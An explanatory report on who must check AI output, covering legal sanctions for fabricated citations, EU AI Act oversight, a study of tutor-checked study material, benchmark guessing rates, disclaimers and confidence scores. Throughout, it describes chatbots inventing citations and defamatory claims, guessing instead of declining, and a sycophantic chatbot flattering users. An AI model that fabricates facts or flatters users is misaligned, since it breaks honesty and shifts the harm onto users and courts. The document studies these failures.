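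An American court has given warnings more weight. In Walters v. OpenAI, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 after ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. The judge relied partly on ChatGPT's warnings and partly on the fact that the journalist hadn't believed the claim. Other American cases are at an earlier stage. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with a defamation suit over statements by Google's former chatbot Bard, but left the new questions about AI for later, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The company LTL LED is seeking more than $100 million from Google over another allegedly invented statement, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that a federal court sent that case back to Minnesota's state courts in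 January 2026.

The people who sued in Munich, Georgia and Delaware did so over false statements about themselves. They hadn't asked the AI anything, so they had no answer to check and hadn't agreed to check one. Air Canada's customer had asked about the airline's own fares. None of these rulings covers the more ordinary case of someone who asks a general assistant about a contract or a medicine, acts on a wrong answer and is harmed as a result. For that person, the terms of use are still the main statement of who should have checked.

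Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, want companies to be held responsible for an AI as they would be for a human employee, even if some products then become unprofitable. They estimate that Google's AI overviews contain 16,000 errors a second, based on a 10% error rate and five trillion searches a year. The estimate is too high because it assumes that every search produces an overview. But even a small fraction of that number would be far too many for human reviewers to check, so a provider held responsible for each error would need to check answers automatically or show fewer overviews.

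### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides oversight between providers and deployers, but only for uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and helping judges with legal research. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An assistant that drafts emails or summarises reports for an ordinary office normally falls outside both articles.

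Ordinary chatbots come under Article 50(1), which has applied since 2 August 2026. Eckert explains that it requires companies to tell people they are communicating with an AI. It doesn't require the answers to be right or anyone to check them.

The Act's main high-risk duties were originally due to start on the same day. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. Guides written before the change may give the old start date, so the current consolidated text of the Act is the better source for deployers in these fields.

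The Act gives people harmed by a wrong answer little direct help. The Munich judges noted that the publishers could have used it to complain to a market surveillance authority, in addition to any claim they had under national law. The judges decided the case under ordinary German law on harm to a company's reputation.

### What lawyers and litigants must check

Lawyers have a much more explicit duty. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, requires them to have a reasonable understanding of what the specific AI tool they use can and can't do, though they don't have to become AI experts. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) lists similar guidance from Texas, California, Michigan and North Carolina. This much guidance makes it hard for a lawyer to claim ignorance of the duty.

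According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), how much a lawyer has to check depends on the task and the tool. The lawyer must check anything that is easy to verify, such as whether a cited case exists. When checking takes a lot of work, the lawyer can turn down the task, do it without AI, or use AI only for the parts that are easy to check. The lawyer can also check everything anyway, or check what is practical, accept the remaining risk and sign. Some of these choices could still leave the lawyer liable, and the lawyer may never rely on the tool without any review.

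Courts have started to write the duty into their own rules. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* (2026), published by the New York State Bar Association, describes a New York rule in force since 1 June 2026 that allows lawyers to use AI in court papers without disclosing it. A model provision, which individual judges may adopt, requires lawyers to review each submission carefully and ensure that it contains no fabricated cases or other material. The article also describes some of the sanctions that courts have imposed:

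| Case | What the lawyers filed | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier | 23 fake citations | Fined the lawyer $5,000 for them |
| Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue | 13 fake citations, and invented quotations from 8 real cases | Entered judgment against the client and made the lawyer liable for the other side's legal fees |
| Cassata v. Michael Macrina Architect | A brief with unchecked AI citations | Fined the junior and the senior lawyer $1,000 each and ordered their firm to pay $8,000 in fees and expenses |
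| Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District | False citations and holdings from unverified AI use | Removed three lawyers from the case and ordered an audit of the firm |

In LeTennier and Flycatcher, the lawyers filed more fake citations after their opponents had caught the first ones, so the penalties were partly for how the lawyers behaved once caught. LeTennier's lawyer pointed out that 90% of the citations were accurate, but this didn't persuade the court. A 10% error rate would be tolerable in a brainstorming tool but is unacceptable in a court filing, where someone has to track down every false citation. The client in Flycatcher lost the case because of errors it was in a poor position to detect.

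In Matter of Julien v. Arthur (2026), a child custody case, a New York appeals court held that people who represent themselves also deserve a sanction for filing an unverified AI-drafted brief with false information. The burden on the court and the other parent is the same whoever wrote the brief. But a person without a lawyer may have used AI because they couldn't afford one, and may not know how to look up a case or tell whether it is still good law.

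*Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 Reddit accounts by people who had used AI for legal problems. A minority described checking the advice before acting, for instance by comparing several models or asking other Reddit users. Most accounts didn't mention checking, but some of those people may have checked without saying so, so the study can't show how often people check. It concludes that checking falls on the people least equipped to do it, which fits with newcomers finding it hard to recognise errors.

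### Where unchecked work goes

When the person who used the AI doesn't check its output, the work often passes to someone who never chose to use AI. In LeTennier and Flycatcher, the opposing lawyers found the fake citations. The judge in Billups complained that it took far longer to respond to the AI-generated fiction than to create it. The judge also thought the opposing lawyers should have reported the errors, and expected all parties to flag such misuse in future. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) cites another case, Noland, as a sign that lawyers may eventually have a duty to verify their opponents' citations as well as their own.

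*AI Debt* (2026) compares this displaced work to technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that someone will have to fix later. AI debt is the accumulated duty to repair AI-generated work that people produced faster than they checked it. Like a loan, it has a principal, an interest rate and a debtor, but the paper notes that the repair often falls to someone other than the debtor, such as a judge, teacher, manager, client or colleague. In the case of the two analysts, the principal might be the 28 minutes of checking and correction that the faster analyst skipped. Interest builds up if a board member copies the wrong revenue figure into a plan and other people base their budgets on it. The paper's argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how much debt any workplace carries.

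The best-known figures on the problem come from a survey about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to work out what it means or correct it. BetterUp, a workplace coaching company, ran the survey with Stanford's Social Media Lab and published the results in September 2025. Of 1,150 full-time employees in the United States, 40% said they had received workslop in the previous month, and they reported spending an average of just under two hours dealing with each instance. BetterUp has a commercial interest in employers worrying about how their staff work together. The employees also had to judge which work came from an AI and estimate from memory how long it had taken to deal with.

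Courts can make a lawyer who filed fake citations pay the other side's fees, which returns some of the cost to the person who caused it. Most offices have no equivalent. A manager who spends two hours repairing a colleague's report usually can't bill the colleague for that time, and the colleague's records may show a productivity gain. *AI Debt* therefore recommends measuring the whole workflow instead of the user's time alone. It also proposes rights for recipients and rules on what has to happen before work counts as done.

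### Does checking cancel out the gain?

*The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) argues that even a lawyer who does all the checking may gain little from AI. Yuvaraj starts from two flaws in AI models: they have no built-in connection to the facts, so they sometimes invent things, and users can't inspect how they reached an answer, so users have to check the answer itself. Because lawyers also have strict duties of honesty to courts and clients, Yuvaraj concludes that they must verify AI output exhaustively.

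The tool's net value is the time and money it saves minus the time and money spent checking its work. Checking matters more when the legal work is more important, so it takes the most time and money in work such as research and drafting, which vendors most want to automate. Yuvaraj concludes that the net value will often be negligible, but calls this a hypothesis in a shorter account, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025).

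Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* gives an invented example in which an AI does ten hours' worth of legal research and returns 25 citations, and the lawyer spends eight hours or more confirming that each case exists and supports the point. At eight hours, that is about 19 minutes per citation. If each took six minutes, the checking would take two and a half hours, and the lawyer would still save most of the ten hours. A lawyer who did the research by hand would also have to read the cases, so some of the eight hours would be needed even without AI.

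A practitioner makes a similar objection in Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, published in November 2025. Lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports, and can save time by editing a decent draft instead of writing from scratch. On this view, AI's value depends on the task, so a lawyer who finds it useless for legal research may still find it useful elsewhere in the same file. The critic also points out that Yuvaraj's paper contains no new measurements of how long lawyers take with and without AI, though the critique doesn't provide any either.

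A reader who replied to the critique explained why AI research can be harder to check than a colleague's. A lawyer can spend a long time searching for an invented case before being sure it doesn't exist. Citations from textbooks and legal databases rarely cause this problem. The reader added that lawyers also have to look for what the AI left out. Software that detects fake citations can shorten the search for an invented case, but it won't find a missing argument.

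The paradox is most convincing for work in which a lawyer must check every statement and has no quick way to do it. It is weaker as a general rule, because Yuvaraj assumes that everything must be checked, whereas *From Process to Evidence* describes a duty that varies with the task and the tool. High stakes justify more checking of a human draft too, and nothing in the argument shows that the work of checking must grow as fast as the time saved. Yuvaraj's main evidence on errors is a study in which AI tools built for law firms gave false information in 17% to 33% of responses. Those tools date from 2024, so the rates may be out of date.

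Timing lawyers on the same tasks with and without AI, and counting the errors left in both sets of work, would settle much of this dispute. Asking them whether they feel faster wouldn't settle it, because their impressions may be wrong. In the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), the cognitive engineer Karen Feigh recalls a trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so the 19% figure is less relevant today than the finding that developers misjudged their own speed.

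### Responsibility without authority

Feigh credits David Woods, another cognitive engineer, with describing this problem in 1985 as a "responsibility-authority double bind." Automation takes over the practical authority in a task because it produces the decision or the draft, but a person remains responsible for the result. For example, a reviewer who has to approve 40 AI-drafted letters before lunch is formally in charge of every letter, even though the AI has in practice determined the content of most of them.

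Making someone responsible for checking can change their behaviour if they are able to check and expect to be penalised for not doing so. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers already check AI-generated briefs because the penalties are worse than the work of checking. Its examples of sanctions and court orders show that courts punish unchecked filings, but not how many lawyers now check. By June 2026 one database had recorded more than 1,000 American cases involving AI fabrications. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contained no fabrications, so the count doesn't show whether the penalties work.

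Whether a penalty makes checking worthwhile depends on its size and the chance of getting caught. Suppose that 5% of AI-assisted briefs contain a fabricated case, that a two-hour check would find 90% of these fabrications, and that the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. If every fabrication that slips through leads to a $5,000 fine, the check costs $600 and saves an average of only $225 in fines. With a penalty of $95,000, apparently the largest so far, checking would save more than it costs even if courts punished only one fabrication in seven. Lawyers also risk damage to their reputation, which may matter more than the fine.

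Rules and training may not be enough to make people check AI answers. The three lawyers in Billups had attended a course on the ethics of using AI. After the false citations came to light, their firm restricted AI use to one program, but the junior lawyer was then found to have broken the policy and drafted at least ten filings with fabrications. Personal experience may have more effect. In a survey of 380 Indian law students, reported in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), those who had come across fabricated citations said they verified more often. But as with the users surveyed in Kenya and Nigeria, this could be because people who verify more often find more errors.

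When people can't do what a duty demands, the duty mostly serves to assign blame. The threat of a sanction may persuade a parent in a custody case not to use AI, but the parent still won't know how to read case law. Even physicians, who are skilled and already answerable for the messages they send to patients, caught at best about a third of the errors planted in the test. Feigh argues that employers who hold workers accountable for AI-assisted output must also give them the time, training and authority to verify it. Article 26 requires nearly the same of deployers in high-risk uses, but doesn't mention time. A deployer can check for this by looking at how many minutes reviewers have for each answer, and whether they can send one back without justifying the delay.

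## Checking or withholding answers before users see them

A deployer can spare users the work of checking by having staff review and correct answers before release, or by having the model decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Both protect people who would never have checked for themselves, including newcomers who wouldn't have recognised the mistake. Review takes staff time, and a refusal leaves the user without an answer.

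### A tutor who checked the material first

In October 2026, Dang and Nguyen, of King's College London, published a study of reviewing AI-generated study materials before students see them, set in a first-year economics course at a UK business school. The course has five weeks of microeconomics and five of macroeconomics, and ends with one exam, with 50 marks for each half. In 2024/25 the macroeconomics lecturer uploaded the slides, readings and assessment guidance to NotebookLM, a Google tool that works only from the documents it is given. For each week's topic, NotebookLM produced a ten-minute podcast, a set of frequently asked questions and a study guide with quiz questions and model answers.

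The students' regular tutor compared all of this with the course documents before anyone else saw it. The tutor checked that definitions matched the slides, that diagrams used the course's terms and that the documents supported the quiz answers, and regenerated sections that were vague or irrelevant. Students then received the material under the tutor's name, with the label "AI-generated and academically verified". The tutor only had to check that drafts agreed with a fixed set of documents, which kept the job small but could have let mistakes in the slides through.

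Microeconomics had no such material that year, and neither half had any the year before. Dang and Nguyen could therefore compare how each half's marks changed between two cohorts of 85 students. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that marks in both halves would have changed by the same amount without the AI material.

| Half of the exam | Average mark, 2023/24 | Average mark, 2024/25 | Students below 30 marks, 2023/24 | Students below 30 marks, 2024/25 |
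|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macroeconomics (checked AI material in 2024/25) | 34.12 | 34.85 | 20 | 9 |
| Microeconomics (no AI material) | 35.87 | 34.26 | 6 | 16 |

Marks rose by 0.73 in macroeconomics and fell by 1.61 in microeconomics, the half without AI material, so the estimated gain is 2.34 marks out of 50. More than two-thirds of that gain comes from the fall in microeconomics. Many British employers require an upper-second degree, for which the boundary is 60%, or 30 marks. The share of students below that boundary fell by 12.9 percentage points in macroeconomics and rose by 11.8 in microeconomics, a fall of 24.7 points in macroeconomics relative to microeconomics.

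The weakest fifth of students gained 8.9 marks by this method, which accounts for about three-quarters of the average gain across all students, while the top three-fifths gained almost nothing. Dang and Nguyen think this is because the material came from the slides and readings, so it helped students who hadn't yet mastered the core content. First-class marks depended on applying that content to unfamiliar cases.

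### Why checking weighs most on weaker students

Dang and Nguyen explain the pattern with what they call *judgement burden*, the expertise and effort a learner needs to tell usable AI output from unusable output before learning from it. It is the learner's share of the verification burden. It depends on how much the output varies in quality and who is responsible for checking it, so the same study guide can impose a much lighter burden if a tutor has checked it than if nobody has.

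They argue that this burden is regressive, like a flat tax on every household. Suppose a study guide defines the real interest rate without subtracting inflation. A strong student loses a few seconds noticing the error, while a weak student has to look the term up, and may instead learn the wrong definition or give up on the guide. Checking also takes time and confidence, which students often have less of if they have paid jobs or long commutes, or are studying in a second language. Extra study material should help weaker students most, but if it is unchecked, some of that help goes to students who can tell which parts are wrong.

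The exam results fit this argument but don't test it, because no group of students received the AI material unchecked. Podcasts and quizzes could help weak students whether or not a tutor had read them first, and answering a question before looking at the answer is a well-established way to remember things. If NotebookLM's drafts contained few serious errors, the tutor's corrections may have contributed little. The study measured exam marks but didn't count the errors in the drafts or the ones the tutor missed, so it can't show what share of the errors the tutor caught.

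It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the material. There was only one earlier cohort, and its marks were more spread out in macroeconomics (standard deviation 7.09) than in microeconomics (4.32). If that cohort had an unusual number of very low macroeconomics marks, some of the improvement at the bottom may be a return to normal. Dang and Nguyen tested part of this by removing the cohort's eight lowest scorers. The average gain then shrinks to 1.41 marks and could easily be due to chance, but the share of marks below the 60% boundary still falls by about 20 percentage points. The threshold result is therefore more robust than the average gain, though the test can't show what marks look like in an ordinary year.

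Students may also have moved revision time from microeconomics to the half with new podcasts. One exam covered both halves, so students revised for both after the podcasts had come out, and such a shift would have lowered their microeconomics marks and raised their marks in the other half. Dang and Nguyen point out that it should also have weakened the correlation between students' marks in the two halves. The correlation instead became stronger, though the change was not statistically significant. The exam paper is a less likely explanation, since the examiner had written it the year before as a resit paper that nobody sat.

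The comparison with microeconomics is still useful. Dang and Nguyen cite a study by Rezvani of a US business course, which found exam scores about 1.5 standard deviations higher in a semester with NotebookLM podcasts but had no second group to show what would have happened without them. Measured the same way, without a second group, the gain in the British course would have been 0.73 marks. A trial that randomly gave some students the checked material and others the first drafts, then compared their marks, would settle the matter.

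Interviews with 36 of the students suggest that the tutor's name mattered. One said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA", meaning the graduate teaching assistant who had checked the answers. Another had listened for mistakes until they saw the label, then relaxed. Others said they stayed critical or became more critical. The quotations come from a research assistant's notes, not recordings. The students had also met the tutor, so an anonymous "expert-reviewed" badge might not have the same effect.

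A student who relaxes because a tutor has checked the material is less likely to catch errors the tutor missed. Dang and Nguyen warn that material can keep its "checked" label after the checking has become cursory, for instance when a course doubles its AI material without giving the tutor more time. They recommend keeping a log of what was checked, when and by whom.

### One check for many readers

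The case for review before release depends largely on how many people read the same material. Suppose an expert needs 60 minutes to check a study guide and each of 85 students would need 15. If all the students checked it, they would spend more than 21 hours in total, so having the expert check it instead would save over 20 hours. Counting only time, the expert's review is worthwhile if at least five students would otherwise have checked the guide.

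Most novices wouldn't check the answers themselves. In the cost model, a 15-minute check that catches half of the errors wasn't worth a novice's time. If the students weren't going to check, the expert saves them no time, and the benefit depends entirely on how good the expert is at finding errors.

If the guide contains one error and nobody checks it, all 85 students are exposed to the error. An expert who catches 90% of errors would cut the average number exposed to between eight and nine. An expert who catches 30%, about the rate the physicians achieved with planted errors, would still leave an average of about 60 exposed. If every student checked instead and had an even chance of spotting the error, about 43 would miss it on average. The weaker expert therefore protects more students than their own checks would only if fewer than 60% of them would check.

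A shared check also concentrates the risk, because an error the expert misses reaches every reader with the expert's endorsement. Fixed material partly offsets this, because one reader's report can get a mistake corrected for everyone. If each of the 85 students independently had a 2% chance of noticing and reporting the error, there would be an 82% chance that at least one would report it. Students who share a misconception won't notice errors independently, so the real figure would be lower, but a visible way to report mistakes is easy to add.

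The real tutor was quicker than the invented expert. The tutor took about 30 minutes to produce and check each week's set. That came to two and a half hours for the half-course, or 1.8 minutes per student. With 300 students, it would have been half a minute each. These are one tutor's estimates, and nobody timed the work independently.

The saving disappears when a model generates answers on demand, because each answer then has only one reader. If the 85 students each ask a chatbot a different question, and the expert takes 15 minutes to check each answer, the checking again takes more than 21 hours in total. The expert now has to do all of it while the students wait, and most of them would go to a chatbot that replied at once.

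Checking answers in advance can still save some work if people keep asking the same questions. Suppose a helpdesk receives 1,000 questions a week, of which 400 are versions of the same 20. An expert could spend an hour on each of 20 standard answers, which is three minutes per question in the first week and almost nothing afterwards, until a policy or price changes. The tool would have to show the approved text word for word, because if the model rephrased it, nobody would have checked the new version. The other 600 questions need a different safeguard, such as a program that checks each answer as it is generated, or a model that withholds an answer when it is too uncertain.

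### Who approves a draft in a small firm

An ordinary business document has one author and a few readers, which places it between a study guide and a chatbot's reply. Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026), in *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, interviewed 27 workers at 21 small and medium-sized firms in Kenya and Nigeria between July and October 2023. The workers said drafting was rarely the hard part. They spent their effort on what the researchers call *release work*, making a draft defensible enough to send to a client. This includes checking claims, finding real evidence when the AI's references turn out to be dead links, and deciding what the AI may not do at all.

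One law firm in Kenya divides this work among several people. A librarian checks the official gazette and the government printers to see whether Parliament has changed a law, and a partner instructs staff to treat AI output as a starting point and go back to the statutes. As with the tutor's check, part of this work can be shared. Once the librarian has confirmed that a statute is current, staff can rely on that confirmation in every document that cites it until the law changes.

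More often, the person who asked for the draft also approves it. Twelve of the 27 interviewees owned or had founded their firm. A financial consultant described cross-checking every response alone before using it, and a research lead at a printing company kept all financial decisions for themselves. The head of an outdoor recreation company said that "someone has to check factual" content before it goes into the firm's work, but this rule helps only if the firm decides who does the checking.

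Having users approve their own drafts protects the client, but users still have to do the checking, and they can miss errors they don't know enough to recognise. A partner in a contracting business had used AI to contribute to a proposal in a field where they had little experience, and was pleased with the result. A trainer in the power sector warned against using AI this way, because people can't review answers outside their expertise. The lawyers had a related difficulty with local law. AI tools gave them "Americanised" answers and missed a scanned Kenyan case that changed how a statute should be read. Only someone who already knew the case would notice it was missing.

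A small firm may still have time for a second reader. The financial consultant said that AI cut two-hour jobs to 30 or 40 minutes. If that estimate leaves out checking, a colleague could spend 20 minutes on each draft and the firm would still save an hour. But the estimate comes from memory, and the interviews cover what people say they do, not how many errors reached clients. The complaints about dead links and outdated knowledge also concern the tools of 2023, though how a firm assigns approval depends much less on the model.

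### Models that decline to answer

People can't review every chatbot answer before a user sees it, but the model can withhold an answer itself. If it gives a wrong date for a court ruling, nobody can correct the date until the user suspects it, whereas a user who is told that the model doesn't know can look the date up elsewhere or leave the question open.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses 3,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software to measure how often models guess instead of declining to answer. It publishes the result as a "hallucination rate", which its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. The newest rates, from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), are 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2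 Sol, both in November. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October's rates: 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

The guessing rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of its answers are wrong. Multiplying the rate by the share of questions the model failed to answer correctly gives the share of all questions it answered wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of questions correctly and had a guessing rate of 11%, so it answered just under 5% of all questions wrongly (11% of the remaining 42%).

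| Model | Guessing rate | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | about 5% | about 37% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | about 2% | about 50% |

The table's accuracy figure for Claude Opus 5.5 is calculated from its net score of 48, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy, after Claude Fable 5.2. If Astra's accuracy was between 65% and 70%, it answered between 18% and 21% of all the questions wrongly.

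The error rate a user sees is the share of wrong answers among those the model gives, which corresponds to *p* in the cost model. Excluding partial answers, it is about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5, 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These figures are much higher than the error rates to expect in everyday use, because the test measures recall of difficult facts. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) made it harder by removing questions that had become too easy. A deployer can use the results to compare how readily models guess, but has to measure *p* on its own users' questions.

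### What users lose when a model declines

Gemini 4 Argon gave the fewest wrong answers of the three, but it also left about half the questions without a full answer. The tradeoff is clearer in an earlier version of the test. In September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), GPT-6 Astra got 63% of all questions right and Gemini 4 Argon got 50%. Of the questions each model couldn't answer correctly, GPT-6 Astra guessed on 51% and Gemini 4 Argon on 15%. Per hundred questions, GPT-6 Astra gave 13 more right answers and about 11 more wrong ones.

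The two models' net scores were almost equal, at 43 and 42, because the score subtracts one point for each wrong answer and nothing for a refusal. This assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right one does good, Gemini 4 Argon is clearly the better choice. GPT-6 Astra is the better choice for someone who can dismiss a bad suggestion at a glance, as in a brainstorm.

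Refusals also take up users' time. Suppose a user who gets no answer needs 15 minutes to find one elsewhere, and never checks the answers the model does give. If an uncaught error wastes 200 minutes, as in the earlier example, the results in the table imply an average loss per question of 37 minutes with Claude Opus 5.5, 15 with Gemini 4 Carbon and 12 with Gemini 4 Argon. If an error wastes only 20 minutes, the order reverses, with losses of 6.1, 6.5 and 7.9 minutes respectively.

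The same reasoning gives a rule for a single question. If *q* is the chance that the model's answer is wrong, *g* the cost of finding the answer another way and *L* the loss from an uncaught error, then declining is better for a user who won't check when

*q* × *L* > *g*

If *g* is 15 minutes and *L* is 200, the model should decline whenever it is more than 7.5% likely to be wrong. For a user with no good alternative, *g* may be hours. The student who needed Burmese scholarship, or a parent in court without a lawyer, could lose more from a refusal than an office worker who can ask a colleague. But those users are also the least able to recognise a wrong answer, and their *L* may be very high. A provider therefore can't help them just by making the model more willing to guess. They need another source when it declines.

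The rule also depends on the model's ability to estimate *q*. If its estimates are poor, the model will still answer some questions wrongly, and it will decline others that it would have answered correctly. In each of these false alarms, the user loses *g* needlessly. The guessing rate doesn't show how many refusals were false alarms, because nobody sees the answers the model withheld.

A model can guess less and still get more answers right. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that when OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra, the guessing rate fell from 92% to 51% and accuracy rose by four points. But newer models sometimes guess more. On the revised questions, GPT-6 Astra had a guessing rate of 50%, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a rate of 59%. Gemini 4 Carbon also guesses more than Gemini 4 Argon, though its accuracy is ten points higher.

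Providers have a reason to prefer a model that guesses, because users notice a refusal immediately but many never find out that an answer was wrong. Tests that count only correct answers also reward guessing, since a guess is sometimes right. Artificial Analysis does count guessing against a model, but its overall ranking gives accuracy twice as much weight as avoiding guesses. A deployer whose users can't check answers should give more weight to avoiding guesses than to accuracy when choosing a model.

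A deployer can also send the questions a model declines to an expert. If the model declines 50 of the helpdesk's 600 less common questions, an expert who spends 15 minutes on each needs 12.5 hours a week, compared with 150 hours to check all 600. The deployer can add any answer that is likely to be useful again to the approved set, so the expert should get fewer questions over time. However, wrong answers that the model gives instead of declining still reach users unchecked.

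## Labelling answers that may be wrong

When a model guesses instead of declining to answer, the deployer can still warn users with a *risk label*, a notice, score or highlight showing that all or part of the answer may be wrong. The label doesn't correct the answer, so users still have to check it themselves. Labels range from one sentence under every answer to shading on individual words. Finer labels give users more information, but in experiments they haven't reliably led to fewer errors.

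### One disclaimer for every answer

A standing disclaimer is the same for right and wrong answers, so at best it makes people more careful in general. A vague one may protect the company in court, but it seems to do little for users. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to flatter and agree with its users. Some saw a banner above the chat throughout. Those whose banner said only that they were talking to an AI rated the chatbot much as people without a banner did. Explicit warnings about sycophancy made the chatbot seem less objective, but had limited effect on how far people followed its advice.

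That experiment concerned personal advice, where errors are hard to define. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study with a similar result for misinformation. Warning people in advance about AI as a source lowered their general trust in it, but didn't reduce how much the AI's false statements influenced their reasoning.

*Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025) offers weaker evidence that disclaimers matter. It reports a survey of 116 students and employees at a German university who regularly used both ChatGPT and the university's own chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o by default. ChatGPT had a notice below the text box saying that it can make mistakes, while the university's chatbot had a warning only on its login page. People trusted the university's chatbot more and reported noticing fewer invented facts in it. But that chatbot also carried the university's logo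 and used a setting that makes answers less random, so the missing notice may not have caused either difference. Reported caution didn't differ significantly between the two chatbots.

The most favourable result for a disclaimer comes from the chickpea-jar experiment by Bo and colleagues. Their 400 participants estimated the contents of two jars and answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw plain advice, another saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, and a third saw it with the model's least certain words shaded. The fourth group saw an argument for an answer but had to work out the answer themselves, which is a kind of friction.

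The advice on the LSAT questions was wrong half the time. The table covers the cases where a participant's first answer differed from the AI's.

| LSAT advice shown with | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

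All three changes reduced overreliance, but people who saw highlights or had to work out the answer also followed correct advice less often. Those two drops could be due to chance, but they are consistent with people relying less on the AI whether it was right or wrong. Only the disclaimer significantly improved Bo and colleagues' ratio for measuring appropriate reliance.

Rejecting right answers matters more in practice than in the experiment, because most tools are wrong far less than half the time. If the experiment's percentages held for 1,000 answers of which 50 were wrong, highlighting would cut the number of wrong answers accepted from 28 to 19, but raise the number of right answers rejected from 323 to 456. The disclaimer would reduce both, from 28 to 22 and from 323 to about 276.

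That improvement is too uncertain to rely on. In the jar task, no label significantly improved the ratio under any of the three definitions of following advice that Bo and colleagues tried. Only one of their twelve overlapping comparisons of the ratio across both tasks was significant, which could easily be luck. Each participant also saw advice on only four questions. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see every day, as hospital staff learn to ignore frequent false alarms.

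### Hedges in the wording

A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" can appear on only some answers, so unlike a standing disclaimer, it can direct users' attention to those answers. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges on answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had given in July 2023. Their 404 participants each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, four of which the AI had answered incorrectly. Two groups saw hedges on a random half of the answers, one group in the first person and the other in an impersonal form such as "There is uncertainty, but". Participants could also use any other source.

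| Group | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% |

First-person hedges cut the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 67% to 52%, without making people do worse on the questions the AI got right. They also raised people's overall accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%, whereas the smaller improvement with impersonal hedges could be due to chance. Even with first-person hedges, people did worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

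Because the hedges appeared at random, they gave no clue to which answers were wrong. They seem to have worked by making people more cautious, and some participants said they checked the links or Google because of a hedge. Hedges that appeared mostly on wrong answers could help more. A provider might still be reluctant to use them, because people were less willing to use the system when it hedged in the first person (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for the version without hedges).

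*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that the models it tested rarely expressed uncertainty unprompted, even when they were wrong. When researchers prompted them to state their confidence, an average of 47% of their confident answers were wrong. The figures will differ for current models, but a deployer who wants useful hedges still needs a way to estimate which answers are doubtful.

### Where confidence scores come from

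There are three common ways to estimate a model's uncertainty. The simplest is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage with its answer. The model generates that number the same way it generates the rest of its text, so "95%" may reflect how people usually write about a subject more than how often the model is right about it.

A developer can also ask the same question several times and see how well the answers agree. If a model reads a contract ten times and answers nine times that the notice period is 30 days, its agreement score is 90%. For longer answers, software first groups the ones that mean the same thing. Repeating the question catches errors that change from one attempt to the next, but not a mistake the model makes every time. If most contracts in its training data had a notice period of 30 days, it might give that answer all ten times for a contract with a 60-day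 period.

The most detailed scores are for individual *tokens*, the words or parts of words that a model generates one at a time. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a low probability for the one it chose is a sign of uncertainty. Bo and colleagues shaded a token strong red if the natural logarithm of its probability was below −1 (a probability below about 37%), and pink if it was between −1 and −0.5 (about 37% to 61%).

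Token probabilities measure uncertainty about the next word, which isn't the same as uncertainty about the facts. If a model gives "film" and "movie" a probability of 45% each, the word it picks turns pink even though no fact is in doubt. Conversely, once a model has written the wrong first name, the matching surname may follow with a probability near 100%.

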